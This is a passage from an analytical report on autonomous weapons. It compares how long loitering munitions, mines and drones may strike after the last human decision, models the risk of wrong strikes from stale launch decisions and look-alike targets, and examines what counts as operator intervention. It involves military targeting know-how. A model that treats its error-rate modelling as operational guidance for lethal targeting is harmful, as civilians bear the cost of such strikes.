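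If an operator approves each dive after looking at the picture, the last human decision about what may be struck comes moments before impact, even if the munition has been circling for hours. IAI's wording also fits a weaker arrangement, in which the operator watches and intervenes only when something looks wrong. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the operator as a supervisor who can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. After aborting, the operator can order the weapon to destroy itself or return to loitering, and in some cases to fly back to base. On that description, the gap between decision and strike might be seconds or hours, depending on whether not intervening counts as a decision.

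Sources also disagree about whether the Harop always has an operator involved. IAI's 2016 announcement contrasts the "autonomous" Harpy with the "man-in-the-loop" Harop. Boulanin and Verbruggen, relying on the defence press, list the Harop among only four operational loitering weapons, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves. The others were the Harpy, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. They add that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences, while operators stay involved against targets such as armoured vehicles.

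I think the SIPRI account is more likely, partly because a camera-guided weapon that can plan and fly its own attack needs little more to attack without an operator. IAI's brochure also lists "autonomous platform operation" beside "man-in-the-loop attack", although the first phrase may refer only to flying. An outsider cannot check which mode a particular Harop was in. The count of four dates from 2017 and covers only weapons that can loiter for more than 30 minutes, so it leaves out small munitions like the one in the Swedish demonstration of 2026.

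Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian military targets, among them artillery, air-defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that operators were reportedly in the loop, and cite an Azerbaijani defence site for the strikes. The strikes show that the weapon works against vehicles, but the list doesn't include launch times, so we can't tell how much time passed between the human decision and each strike.

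IAI also sells a smaller munition that combines the two approaches. According to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), it carries both a radar seeker and a camera, flies for one hour and has a range of 100 kilometres. IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" and also a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. Used automatically, the munition could strike up to an hour after the last human decision. At its stated speed of 200 knots it would cover 370 kilometres in that hour, so the 100-kilometre limit may come from the reach of the data link or from a much slower cruising speed.

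### What the UN Panel reported about the Kargu-2

The most famous claim about an autonomous weapon in combat concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. It comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. In 2020 the Tripoli government's Turkish-backed forces drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", together with other loitering munitions, hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

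That second sentence is the strongest evidence for a long gap, because no human makes a decision after launching a munition that attacks without a link. But it describes how the weapons had been set up, and the Panel does not connect it to any particular strike. The "or" in the previous sentence also leaves unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. "Remotely engaged" fits an operator at a screen at least as well as a munition flying by itself. The Panel gives no date, place, death toll or flight time for any Kargu-2 attack, so the gap cannot be calculated.

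Its account of the campaign draws on confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published analyses, social media commentary and its own analysis. It lists the Kargu-2 among deliveries that broke the embargo and gives 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the transfer. It also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April. Of the two, only the Harpy is designed to work without an operator, but it received almost none of the attention.

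Some of what people remember about the case is not in the Panel's text:

- IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* dates the event to a skirmish in March 2020. The Panel's narrative has only 27 March, when the prime minister in Tripoli announced the offensive.
- A press commentary that the ICRC reprints in its casebook has Haftar's retreating forces suffering "significant casualties" from the drones. In the Panel's paragraph those words refer to Pantsir air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying.
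- UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* describes Kargu-2s striking a column that was retreating from Tripoli. The Panel mentions convoys and retreating forces in general and does not single out a column.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu notes that the Panel does not say for certain that unsupervised weapons killed anyone. He also describes the Kargu-2 as a weapon with manual and autonomous modes, designed for use against people, unlike the Harpy. Zak Kallenborn, whose article had drawn much of the attention to the case, writes in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that it is unclear from the evidence whether the Kargu-2 attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can".

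The Turkish side denied the claim. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, insisted that an operator presses a button, the EurAsian Times reported. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the way the final order is issued in the Turkish system "works very clearly", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an interest in defending the product and the army, and neither provided a flight log. Their version and the Panel's are both consistent with a weapon that has two modes. The gap between decision and strike was probably a matter of seconds if operators approved each attack, but it could have lasted from launch until the quadcopter's small batteries ran out if the munitions searched by themselves.

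### Weapons that governments gave up

The United States had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in its inventory in the 1980s and retired it in the 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a loitering munition but don't give its endurance. Despite its name, it has no functional relation to the land-attack Tomahawk, which flies to a location chosen in advance. Searching for ships seems riskier than searching for air-defence radars, because tankers and ferries are also ships, while few civilian objects transmit like a missile battery.

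Several governments then tried to build successors. The American LOCAAS was meant to find tanks, and an earlier project, Tacit Rainbow, was meant to loiter and attack radars. Germany worked on a munition called Taifun or TARES, and Britain on one called BLADE. None entered service. Boulanin and Verbruggen blame cost, technical trouble and the controversy about letting a machine do the targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times, but this may not have been decisive, because cost overruns alone end many weapons programmes. The cancellations left the market for large autonomous radar-hunting weapons to Israel, which sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

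### Mines that release a torpedo

The longest gaps are at sea, where a weapon can wait without burning fuel. Most naval mines explode where they lie. When a ship passes, an encapsulated torpedo mine releases a torpedo that homes in on a nearby target. The United States had such mines for years but has retired them. In 2015 Russia and China had one type in service, the PMK-2.

Scharre and Horowitz usually leave mines out of discussions of autonomous weapons because mines are simple and therefore predictable, and because the people who lay them know where they are. The second reason is weaker for the PMK-2. The crew knows where its capsule is, but the torpedo swims off and strikes somewhere else, so distance as well as time separates the decision from the strike. Scharre and Horowitz accept this and regard the weapon as arguably closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. They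 give no figure for how long a PMK-2 stays live. It can last as long as its batteries and sensors do, unless the people who lay it set an earlier limit.

The table puts the weapons roughly in order of the longest gap they allow, with the Kargu-2 last because its gap is unknown.

| Weapon | Longest time after launch | Distance or area | What people fixed beforehand | Contact after launch | Kind of evidence |
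|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | Up to 90 km | One particular radar | Not given | Range divided by speed, by Scharre and Horowitz |
| Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Not reported; probably minutes | Target 14 km from the front line | The place to fly to | None | Field report based on wreckage and code |
| Mini Harpy | 1 hour | 100 km range | Area of interest | Operator can abort | Maker's claim, IAI |
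| Cruise missile at a fixed place | Up to several hours | Varies | The exact location | Some types, such as Tomahawk Block IV | Analysts' overview, Scharre and Horowitz |
| Harpy, older version | At least 2.7 hours, perhaps over 6 | 500 km range | Area, signals, priorities | None | Range divided by speed; inference from Ynetnews |
| Harpy, current version | About 9 hours | Some 1,080 km of track | Area, signals, scenarios, where to crash | None | Press and sellers' claims |
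| Harop | 9 hours; seconds if an operator approves the dive | A designated area | Area and target types | Operator can abort | Maker's claim, IAI; combat use reported without times |
| PMK-2 mine | Not given; as long as the mine stays live | Reach of the torpedo from the capsule | The spot on the seabed | Not given | Analysts' overview, Scharre and Horowitz |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Not established | Not established | Programmed to attack without a link | Not established for any strike | Official document, UN Panel of Experts on Libya |

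### Vessels that stay at sea for weeks

Uncrewed boats and submarines can stay out far longer than any Harpy, but a vessel's endurance is different from its decision-to-strike gap. A vessel that carries only sonar, radar or cameras cannot strike anything itself, and it affects a gap only when it passes a contact to something armed. If a drifting sensor reports a ship at noon and an officer fires a missile at that ship at 12:20, the gap starts with the officer's decision, and the weeks the sensor spent at sea don't count.

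For armed vessels too, the gap depends on whether a person or the vessel itself fires. When an operator steers an explosive boat into a ship by camera, the gap is a matter of seconds, even after an all-night voyage. An uncrewed submarine may instead be allowed to fire torpedoes at anything that matches a stored sound, and its gap starts when it leaves port or when it last receives an order that changes what it can attack.

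Uncrewed submarines are hard to contact because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. To receive a message, a submarine generally has to come near the surface or put up an antenna, which makes it easier to find. Its operators are therefore more tempted than most to leave it alone for weeks, and they have fewer chances to update what it may strike.

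## How a launch decision goes out of date as time passes and the search area grows

A crew launches a weapon based on what it knows at that moment, and this knowledge gets older while the weapon flies. How much that matters depends on how fast the target can move, how soon it may stop being a target, how much ground the sensor covers and how many other objects look like the target. A simple model can put rough numbers on these, using illustrative round figures as inputs because armed forces seldom publish measured ones.

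### Where the target may be

If a vehicle can drive at speed v, it can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt around the place where scouts last saw it, where t is the time since the sighting. The circle's area is π(vt)², so it grows with the square of the delay. At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes and about 31,400 after two and a half hours.

Suppose the crew that launched its loitering munition at 10:00 had wanted to hit one particular truck, which scouts saw at the moment of launch. When the munition reached its search area at 10:40, the truck could have been anywhere in about 2,200 square kilometres. A munition that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 2 kilometres wide covers 360 square kilometres an hour, so it would need over six hours to search that area, which would keep growing in the meantime. With these figures, from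 about two minutes after the sighting, the area grows faster than the munition can search it. A crew with old information therefore needs a fresh report, or has to send the weapon after a type of vehicle and hope that one is there. This is part of the reason people choose categories of target instead of particular ones.

The US Air Force had this problem with Iraqi Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. A launcher could drive off within five minutes of firing, long before an aircraft arrived. Marzolf, in *Time Critical Targeting*, a study for the US Air Force's Air University, explains that designers developed the small LOCAAS munition to search for such launchers. A vehicle fleeing at 35 miles an hour could be anywhere in 107 square miles after ten minutes and 962 after thirty. Since one LOCAAS could search about 25 square miles, the Air Force would need five of them in the first case and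 39 in the second. (Marzolf's figure for a 20-mile-an-hour vehicle after thirty minutes, 707 square miles, seems to be a slip. The formula gives 314, and 707 is the area after 45 minutes.)

Marzolf concludes that the munitions have to arrive before the launcher fires or soon afterwards. A munition that arrives before the launcher fires has to wait overhead. It can then react within seconds, but the human decision to send it gets older as it waits.

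The circle covers everywhere the target could be, which is often far more than the area where it is likely to be. *Two Motion Strategies* (Forrest, 1982), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, studies the case of a submarine that a surveillance system has just spotted. If the submarine picks a random course, and a random speed weighted towards its maximum, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. A sensor that sees one kilometre in every direction, placed inside a circle whose radius grows at 40 kilometres an hour, then has a 1% chance of finding it after 15 minutes and a 0.01% chance after two and a half hours. But a searcher who learns the submarine's heading has to search only a line. Roads help in much the same way on land. *Mobile Target Tracking by Networked Uninhabited Autonomous Vehicles via Hospitability Maps* (Kanchanavally, Ordóñez and Layne) uses terrain to predict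 where a vehicle has gone while a drone was still identifying it. A target that keeps changing course also tends to stay nearer its last known position than one on a steady course would, so its likely area eventually grows in proportion to time rather than time squared.

### Whether it is still a target

A building or vehicle can also stop being a target, for example when a headquarters moves out of the building, or when the crew abandons the vehicle or friendly troops capture it. If such a change happens at a constant rate h per hour, the probability that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−ht). If a headquarters moves every 24 hours on average, the probability that it has moved is 4% after one hour and 31% after nine. The probability is 50% in the earlier case where planners settled everything at 20:00 and the munition struck at 12:51 the next day.

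A launch decision is more likely to go out of date when any one of several changes would make it wrong. Suppose the headquarters moves every 24 hours on average, friendly troops reach the place after 48 hours on average, and displaced families move in after 72. Although each change is fairly unlikely by itself, the chance that at least one has happened is 7% after an hour and 50% after nine.

If headquarters move at a constant rate, one that has stayed in place for twenty hours is no more likely to leave in the next hour than one that has just arrived. The rate is rarely constant, because staffs move when they hear a drone or have spent too long on the radio. A rocket launcher may sit still all day and then leave minutes after firing. If launchers leave at a constant rate after firing and take five minutes on average, 86% of them have gone after ten minutes.

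A launch decision can go out of date while the missile is in flight, even when the pilot chose one particular target only moments earlier. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a HARM anti-radar missile at a Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reports that the aircraft fired in self-defence and that the radar was active at the time. The missile wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, 40 miles beyond the border, though CBS News reported that no one was hurt. The usual explanation is that the crew switched off the radar and the missile lost the signal it was following.

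If the vehicle has driven away, the danger is that the seeker will find something else instead, whereas a vehicle that is still there after its crew has surrendered still matches the seeker's target profile.

### How much ground the sensor covers

The area a weapon searches is the width of its sensor strip times its speed times the search time, A = w × u × t. A weapon with a 2-kilometre strip and a speed of 180 kilometres an hour searches 180 square kilometres in half an hour and 2,160 in six hours.

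Real strips may be narrower. Marzolf describes LOCAAS as flying at about 200 miles an hour and covering 25 square miles in 15 minutes, which implies a strip about half a mile (800 metres) wide. A slide from a briefing on the weapon, the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Targets*, advertises up to 100 square nautical miles for a dispenser of four munitions, or 25 each (about 33 ordinary square miles). Both sources may be reporting the same figure of 25 with different units, but either one implies a strip much narrower than 2 kilometres. For a given flight time, a narrower strip lowers every risk calculated below, but it also lowers the chance of finding the target.

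### When there is nothing left to hit

A look-alike is an object that the software could mistake for a target, such as a tanker lorry that resembles a missile launcher. Suppose look-alikes are scattered at random, with an average of 0.5 per square kilometre, and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a target. This gives an average of 0.0005 false matches per square kilometre. If no real target is present, the chance of at least one false match in a search of A square kilometres is 1 − e^(−0.0005A), which is 9% after half an hour and 66% after six hours.

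Jacques (2002), of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, uses the same formula in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. He modelled munitions that search an area by themselves and are lost in their first attack. He calls the number of false matches per square kilometre the false target attack rate. His graphs cover rates from 0.001 to 0.1, so even the lowest is twice the illustrative rate. The table shows the chance of a false match at several rates when no real target is present.

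| False matches per km² | After 30 minutes (180 km²) | After 6 hours (2,160 km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (illustrative) | 9% | 66% |
| 0.001 (Jacques's lowest) | 16% | 88% |
| 0.005 | 59% | Over 99% |
| 0.01 | 83% | Over 99% |

Jacques's rates are inputs that he varied to see how the results changed. He says that flight tests in which the munition stays attached to an aircraft can measure how often the software errs, but the density of look-alikes depends on the place and the target. He expects a far lower rate for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. A rate that a manufacturer measures on a test range is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the next war unless someone has also counted the vehicles where that war will be fought.

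Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, are more confident. They write that planners can get all the relevant parameters from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's "order of battle", its list of units and equipment. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, also takes the number of look-alikes from "readily available battlespace intelligence". But a list of enemy units does not include delivery vans or school buses. Even if planners counted civilian traffic, the count would go out of date just as a report on a headquarters does.

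### When real targets are there

Now suppose there are also 0.01 real targets per square kilometre, and the sensor recognises 90% of those it passes. The weapon then finds 0.009 real matches and 0.0005 false ones per square kilometre. A single-shot weapon strikes the first match it finds, and the chance that this match is false is 0.0005 / 0.0095, or about 5%. A longer search makes a strike more likely, but the proportion of wrong strikes stays the same. The formulas of Kish and colleagues give the same result when the densities are constant.

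With these inputs the munition strikes after 18 minutes of searching on average, so a weapon with hours of fuel rarely uses it.

The 5% depends heavily on the sensor and assumes a very good one. Kish and colleagues use a curve that links the chance of recognising a real target to the chance of mistaking a look-alike for one. With the sensor quality they assume throughout, a threshold loose enough to recognise 90% of real targets also accepts 8% of look-alikes, about 80 times the illustrative rate. If their curve applied to the densities above, the first strike would be wrong 82% of the time. If the crew tightened the threshold until the sensor recognised only half of the real targets, it would accept 1% of look-alikes, and the first strike would still be wrong half the time. The comparison is rough, because their look-alikes may be harder to tell from real targets than an average civilian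 vehicle is.

Marzolf considers requiring an exact match before the weapon strikes. He writes that the weapon would then identify targets with high confidence but would seldom find one, even when it flew past real targets. Jacques and his colleagues worked on such trade-offs because a munition that bypasses every target is useless to an air force. Anyone who buys these weapons will face the same pressure to accept looser matches.

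### A long wait is itself a warning

In the two cases above, the planners know whether targets are present. In practice they are uncertain, and the flight provides evidence of whether targets are there. If they are there at the assumed density, 82% of munitions will have struck something within half an hour. If a munition has flown for an hour without a match, the most likely explanation is that the targets were never there or have left.

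The table assumes that the planners were 90% sure at launch that the targets were there, and that the munition always flies over new ground. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The last two columns count all the munitions that have struck by that time.

| Search time | Chance targets are there, if nothing has matched yet | Chance that a strike now is wrong | Real target struck by now | Look-alike struck by now |
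|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 8% | 70% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 26% | 18% | 82% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 1% | 80% | 85% | 8% |
| 6 hours | Nearly 0 | Nearly 100% | 85% | 11% |

Long loitering is therefore most dangerous when the targets that the crew assumed at launch have gone. A munition that has found nothing for two hours and then dives is probably diving at a look-alike, although neither the software nor the planners' confidence at launch has changed. A planner who reads that the weapon's first strike is wrong 5% of the time may miss this and apply the figure to a strike at any point in the flight. A one-hour limit lowers the chance of a correct strike by three percentage points and the chance of a wrong one by five.

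The table understates the problem because it leaves out the chance that targets present at the start will leave during the flight, as with the headquarters. Including that chance would lower the planners' confidence even without evidence from the search.

Software designers can make this worse. Kish and colleagues also calculated how a munition should adjust its matching threshold in flight to maximize its chance of hitting a target. Without a cap on false attacks, the best schedule loosens the threshold throughout the flight, until near the end the sensor accepts everything as a target. They call this a "go for broke" tactic, and it makes sense in their model because attacking a look-alike just before the fuel runs out sacrifices nothing. With a strict cap, the threshold stays nearly constant. The gain over a fixed threshold was at most 3.6% in the two scenarios where look-alikes and targets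 were mixed evenly, so leaving the feature out sacrifices little performance.

The model also assumes that the target is in the area, or that targets occur there at a known density. If the targets may have left and wrong strikes cause harm, a long search without a match is a reason to tighten the threshold.

### What limits on time, area and strikes can do

Someone who wants to keep the chance of a wrong strike low can limit the search time, the search area or the number of strikes. These limits are partly interchangeable because the risk depends on the area the sensor covers, which is the product of time, speed and strip width. If a commander accepts a 10% chance of a false match when no targets are present, the search can cover 211 square kilometres at the illustrative rate. The munition with the 2-kilometre strip covers that area in 35 minutes, and one with an 800-metre strip at the same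 speed takes nearly an hour and a half. Two munitions with the wider strip could each search different ground for just under 18 minutes.

A time limit for each munition therefore achieves little if the crew can launch any number of them. Ten munitions that each search for half an hour have the same 59% chance of at least one false match as one munition that searches for five hours. The ten could also strike ten wrong objects rather than one.

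Beyond this shared effect, the three limits work differently. Only a time limit reduces ageing, since a headquarters moves out just as often when the search area is small. An area limit lets the crew choose the ground and leave out the village. A strike limit caps the number of wrong strikes. Over six hours of searching empty ground, a weapon that could strike repeatedly would have a 66% chance of at least one wrong strike and a 29% chance of two or more. Limiting it to one strike would rule out a second wrong strike, but the chance of making one would still be 66%.

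An area limit helps most when the crew knows roughly where the target is. In a third scenario, Kish and colleagues put the target near a known point, with a typical error of half a distance unit in each direction, and let the munition spiral outwards to five units. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% required a fixed threshold so strict that the munition attacked the real target only 6% of the time. By their formulas, stopping the search at one unit would raise this to about 54% under the same cap, because beyond that distance the munition would mostly encounter look-alikes. Kish and colleagues get a similar improvement by letting the software switch the sensor off partway out, but a boundary that the crew enters before launch is simpler and easier to check afterwards.

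### Where the model breaks down

Civilian vehicles cluster, although the model assumes they are spread evenly. Suppose the 90 look-alikes in a 180-square-kilometre search area all stand in one town of 4 square kilometres. If the munition searches the whole area, its chance of a false match is still 9%, but it runs this entire risk in the 40 seconds it spends over the town. Cutting the search from 30 minutes to 20 would not reduce the risk if the town comes early in the route, whereas excluding the town would remove it. The software is also more likely to mistake each look-alike for a target in the town, where a wrong strike would do the most harm. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition worsens quickly as the surroundings become more cluttered and the weather deteriorates, and Marzolf reports that LOCAAS-type software had trouble telling real targets from look-alikes in cluttered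 terrain.

A second munition can check what the first one found, and two independent mistakes on the same object are much rarer than one. The check helps less if the munitions' errors are correlated, as they may be. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a thesis from the same Air Force institute, credits such checks with lowering and steadying the rate of false attacks. In Jacques's worst case, where false matches are common, requiring a second munition to confirm the target raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. With few false matches and a powerful warhead, it lowered the chance slightly because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target.

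But these calculations assume that the two munitions make errors independently. In another example, Jacques mixes three kinds of look-alike that the software mistakes for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, a second will make the same mistake 14.5% of the time, because the object is probably one of the more deceptive kind. In a more extreme case, a particular lorry resembles a launcher so closely that the software always accepts it. Every munition with the same profile will then accept it too, and a confirmation adds nothing. Munitions from one production batch usually share both profile and software. Jacques suggests sending the second munition from a different direction, which may help if the resemblance depends on the angle.

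The same issue affects the risk of a false match when a munition circles over ground it has already searched. A 100-square-kilometre area takes 17 minutes to cover, so in six hours the munition would pass over everything more than twenty times. If each look-alike had a new chance of being mistaken for a target on every pass, the risk would be 66%, as it would be over new ground. If the software instead classified each object the same way on every pass, the risk would stay at 5% however long the munition circled. The actual risk is somewhere in between, because the light changes, the munition sees objects from new angles and new vehicles drive in. On a busy road it would be closer to 66%.

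The enemy also builds decoys to match the target profile. Nine decoys in the half-hour search area of 180 square kilometres, each fooling the sensor 90% of the time, would raise the share of wrong first strikes from 5% to over 80%. A decoy in an empty field uses up one of the attacker's munitions and protects the real targets. It may also protect civilians, because a single-shot weapon that hits a decoy cannot hit anything else. But a decoy beside a house puts people nearby in danger.

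Soldiers who hear a loitering munition will switch off their radar, drive under trees or leave, but most civilians will not react. A farmer who doesn't know that his tractor resembles a rocket launcher will keep ploughing. The model assumes that real targets disappear at random, at a steady rate per hour. Against a competent enemy, the weapon's arrival would raise that rate, so a growing share of the objects still in view would be ones that nobody meant to strike.

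## Whether new instructions in flight count as human intervention

After launch, a crew with a radio link to its weapon can bring the launch decision up to date by sending updated tasking, an instruction that changes or confirms the target, target type, search area or time limit. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that can strike "without further intervention by an operator", but it doesn't specify whether updated tasking is an intervention. If every message counted as an intervention, an army could radio a munition once during a six-hour flight and deny that it is autonomous.

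### What each message settles

Operators can send quite different things over the same link.

| Message | What the sender has usually learned | What the message settles | What the software still settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh position for the same target | Where scouts have just seen that vehicle | Where to look for a target that people chose | Which object at that position is the vehicle |
| New search area | Where such targets are now, or where civilians have gone | The ground on which the weapon may strike | Which object, and when |
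| New target type | What the enemy has in the area | The kind of object | Which object, where and when |
| Approval of one detected object | What the object looks like, if there is a picture | The particular target | Only the final approach |
| Extension of the time limit | Often nothing about the ground | How long the search may last | Which object, where and when |
| Signal that the link is alive | Nothing | Nothing | Which object, where and when |

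A new position helps most when the target moves. For the vehicle that drives at 40 kilometres an hour, a new sighting after two hours shrinks the area where it could be from about 20,000 square kilometres to almost nothing, though the area grows back to 140 if the munition needs ten minutes to get there. Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary until 2017, describes how the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile searched for moving ships in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). If the missile found no ship at the end of its flight, it used radar to search all the water its target could have reached at top speed since launch. A new position would have shrunk that search area and reduced the number of other ships the missile might find.

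Operators can redirect a Block IV Tomahawk, a land-attack cruise missile, to a new target in flight, which is a stronger intervention than an instruction that leaves the target unchanged. If the message arrives 90 minutes into a two-hour flight, the gap between decision and strike falls from two hours to 30 minutes. But planners may have studied the original building for days and the new one for only a few minutes, so the newer decision may be less informed.

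Changing the search area or target type is a decision, but it does not select a target in the Pentagon's sense. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that contains the American definition, limits target selection to identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who switches a munition from rocket launchers to tanks has therefore not selected a target, however carefully they considered the change.

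A message extending the time limit is the most misleading kind, because operators are most likely to send it when the weapon has fuel left and has found nothing. Suppose a munition searches 360 square kilometres of new ground an hour, with the same illustrative densities of targets and look-alikes as before, and planners were 90% sure at launch that targets were there. If it finds nothing in the first hour, a second hour gives it a 24% chance of hitting a real target and a 14% chance of hitting a look-alike. If it still finds nothing, a third hour gives it a 1% chance of hitting a real target and a 16% chance of hitting a look-alike.

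A computer can send the signal confirming that the communication link works, even when no operator is present. The signal shows that an operator could reach the weapon to stop it, but it does not affect what the weapon may hit.

### Two readings of "intervention"

Under what might be called the any-input reading, a weapon falls outside the definition if an operator gives it any input after launch. An operator who moves a search area has intervened in the ordinary sense of the word, has thought about the mission again, and shares responsibility for what follows. The Geneva wording of September 2026 leaves more room for this reading than the American wording because it has no starting point and does not include the word "further".

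But both definitions depend on what a weapon can do, and a munition that would have kept searching without the message can still strike without one.

The rules on autonomous weapons also provide for operators sending the weapons new instructions. The Pentagon's directive lets a weapon that exceeds its time or area limits continue once it gets more operator input, and the directive still covers the weapon afterwards. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS forbids a system from significantly changing its mission parameters "without human intervention". That rule would make little sense if the draft stopped covering a weapon once a human intervened to change its parameters.

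An operator's message can make a weapon more autonomous. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now search for them one by one. Suppose the commander then radios permission to attack any tank in the area. Until that message, the swarm was semi-autonomous under the directive, because people had chosen a particular formation. The message makes it autonomous, because "any tank" is only a type of target. The any-input reading would wrongly count the same message as human intervention that keeps the swarm from being autonomous.

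On the strike-specific reading, only input about the particular strike counts as intervention, and any other message starts a new autonomous period. The Pentagon's definition of target selection and the ICRC's definition of activation both support this reading. If a munition must stop searching at 10:00 and an operator gives it two more hours, any strike after 10:00 depends on that extension, which therefore works as a second activation.

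Restarting the clock at every message is too generous, because an operator could shift a boundary by a hundred metres every half hour and the army could then report that no gap ever exceeded 30 minutes. A sensible restriction is to restart the clock only for the part of the choice that the sender has checked against newer information. If the sender moves the area after seeing new aerial pictures, the clock restarts for the area but not for the target type. Confirming the existing area after looking at new pictures also restarts the clock for the area, but an extension based on no new information doesn't restart it.

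Work would probably find this too strict. By his principles, a human decision to launch is enough if the strike follows directly from it and stays within authorised limits of space and time. He suggests adding points at which a person reviews the system's status and stops it, lets it continue or changes the plan, but only "when feasible and valuable". This is reasonable for the anti-tank submunitions in his example, which attack within seconds of release. For a weapon that searches for hours, he doesn't say how old the launch decision may be. Even by his principles, an extension changes one of the authorised limits, so whoever sends the extension ought to know as much as the person who approved the launch.

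The Pentagon could settle some of this when it rewrites the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the White House memorandum of June 2026 also requires an annual review. The glossary would need an entry for "intervention" or "operator input", which it lacks.

### Six hours with two updates

In a hypothetical mission, a crew launches a drone with three small guided bombs at 6:00. The drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour, and its task is to attack rocket launchers on the east bank of a river until 10:00. It makes its first strike at 7:30.

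At 8:00 the operator sees from new aerial pictures that the launchers have crossed the river, and moves the search area to the west bank. The drone strikes there at 9:30. At 10:00 the time limit expires. The drone still has fuel and a bomb, so the operator extends the limit to 12:00 without looking at new pictures. The third strike comes at 11:45.

| Strike | Any-input reading | Strike-specific reading, every message restarts the clock | Strike-specific reading, only checked parts restart |
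|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | Autonomous; 1 h 30 min and 180 km since launch | 1 h 30 min, 180 km | 1 h 30 min, 180 km |
| 9:30 | Not autonomous, so no gap to report | 1 h 30 min, 180 km | Area 1 h 30 min, 180 km; type 3 h 30 min, 420 km |
| 11:45 | Not autonomous, so no gap to report | 1 h 45 min, 210 km | Area 3 h 45 min, 450 km; type 5 h 45 min, 690 km |

Each distance is how far the drone has flown since the decision in question. If any input counts as human intervention, the drone stops being autonomous at 8:00 although its software works exactly as before, and the strike based on the oldest information has no reported gap.

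The difference between 1 hour 45 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes matters for the people on the west bank. If launchers stay there for six hours on average and leave at a constant rate, a launcher in the 8:00 pictures has a 25% chance of being gone after the shorter time and a 46% chance after the longer one. An army that counted the time from the extension would report its operator's information as much more recent than it was.

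Suppose that at 10:00 the drone also sends a picture of a launcher, the operator approves the strike, and the bomb lands at 10:02. The gap for this strike is two minutes, and a person has chosen the target on either reading. But the approval covers only that launcher. If the drone drops a fourth bomb at 11:45 without the operator's approval, the area decision behind that strike still dates from 8:00.

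### When the weapon supplies the information

Operators commonly approve strikes over a video link, though the link may not last until the strike. Just Security reports that operators piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive. If the link failed, the munition could keep pursuing the target they had selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked target groups on their screens. Each drone's software could then continue without a signal and identify and prioritise targets. The gap therefore starts when the operator makes a selection, and the software may determine which aircraft in the group a drone hits. The result is more predictable on an airfield than on a road, because parked aircraft seldom move in the last few seconds.

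In these cases the operator's information comes from the weapon itself, so its value depends on what the weapon transmits. If the operator sees only a label such as "rocket launcher, 87%", approving it just repeats the software's judgement. In the earlier model, when a munition finds its first match after two hours, that match is wrong about 80% of the time. An operator who approves every label leaves that figure unchanged. If the operator instead sees clear pictures, recognises every real target and rejects nine in ten look-alikes, only 29% of the approved matches are wrong. Both operators approve a particular object seconds before impact, so the length of the gap between decision and strike does not measure the quality of the decision.

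The same caution applies to an update based on the weapon's reports. If the munition has reported 12 matches near a village and the operator shrinks the search area to the village, the decision is new, but a single software error may have produced all 12 matches. A report that the munition has found nothing is often more useful, because it suggests that the targets have left.

### Messages between machines

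Suppose an unarmed drone in the six-hour mission detects a launcher on the west bank at 9:24 and sends the launcher's position to the armed drone, which strikes at 9:30. At that point the information is six minutes old, but the last human decision is an hour and a half old. The message probably makes the strike more accurate, but it does not shorten the gap on either reading because no person wrote it.

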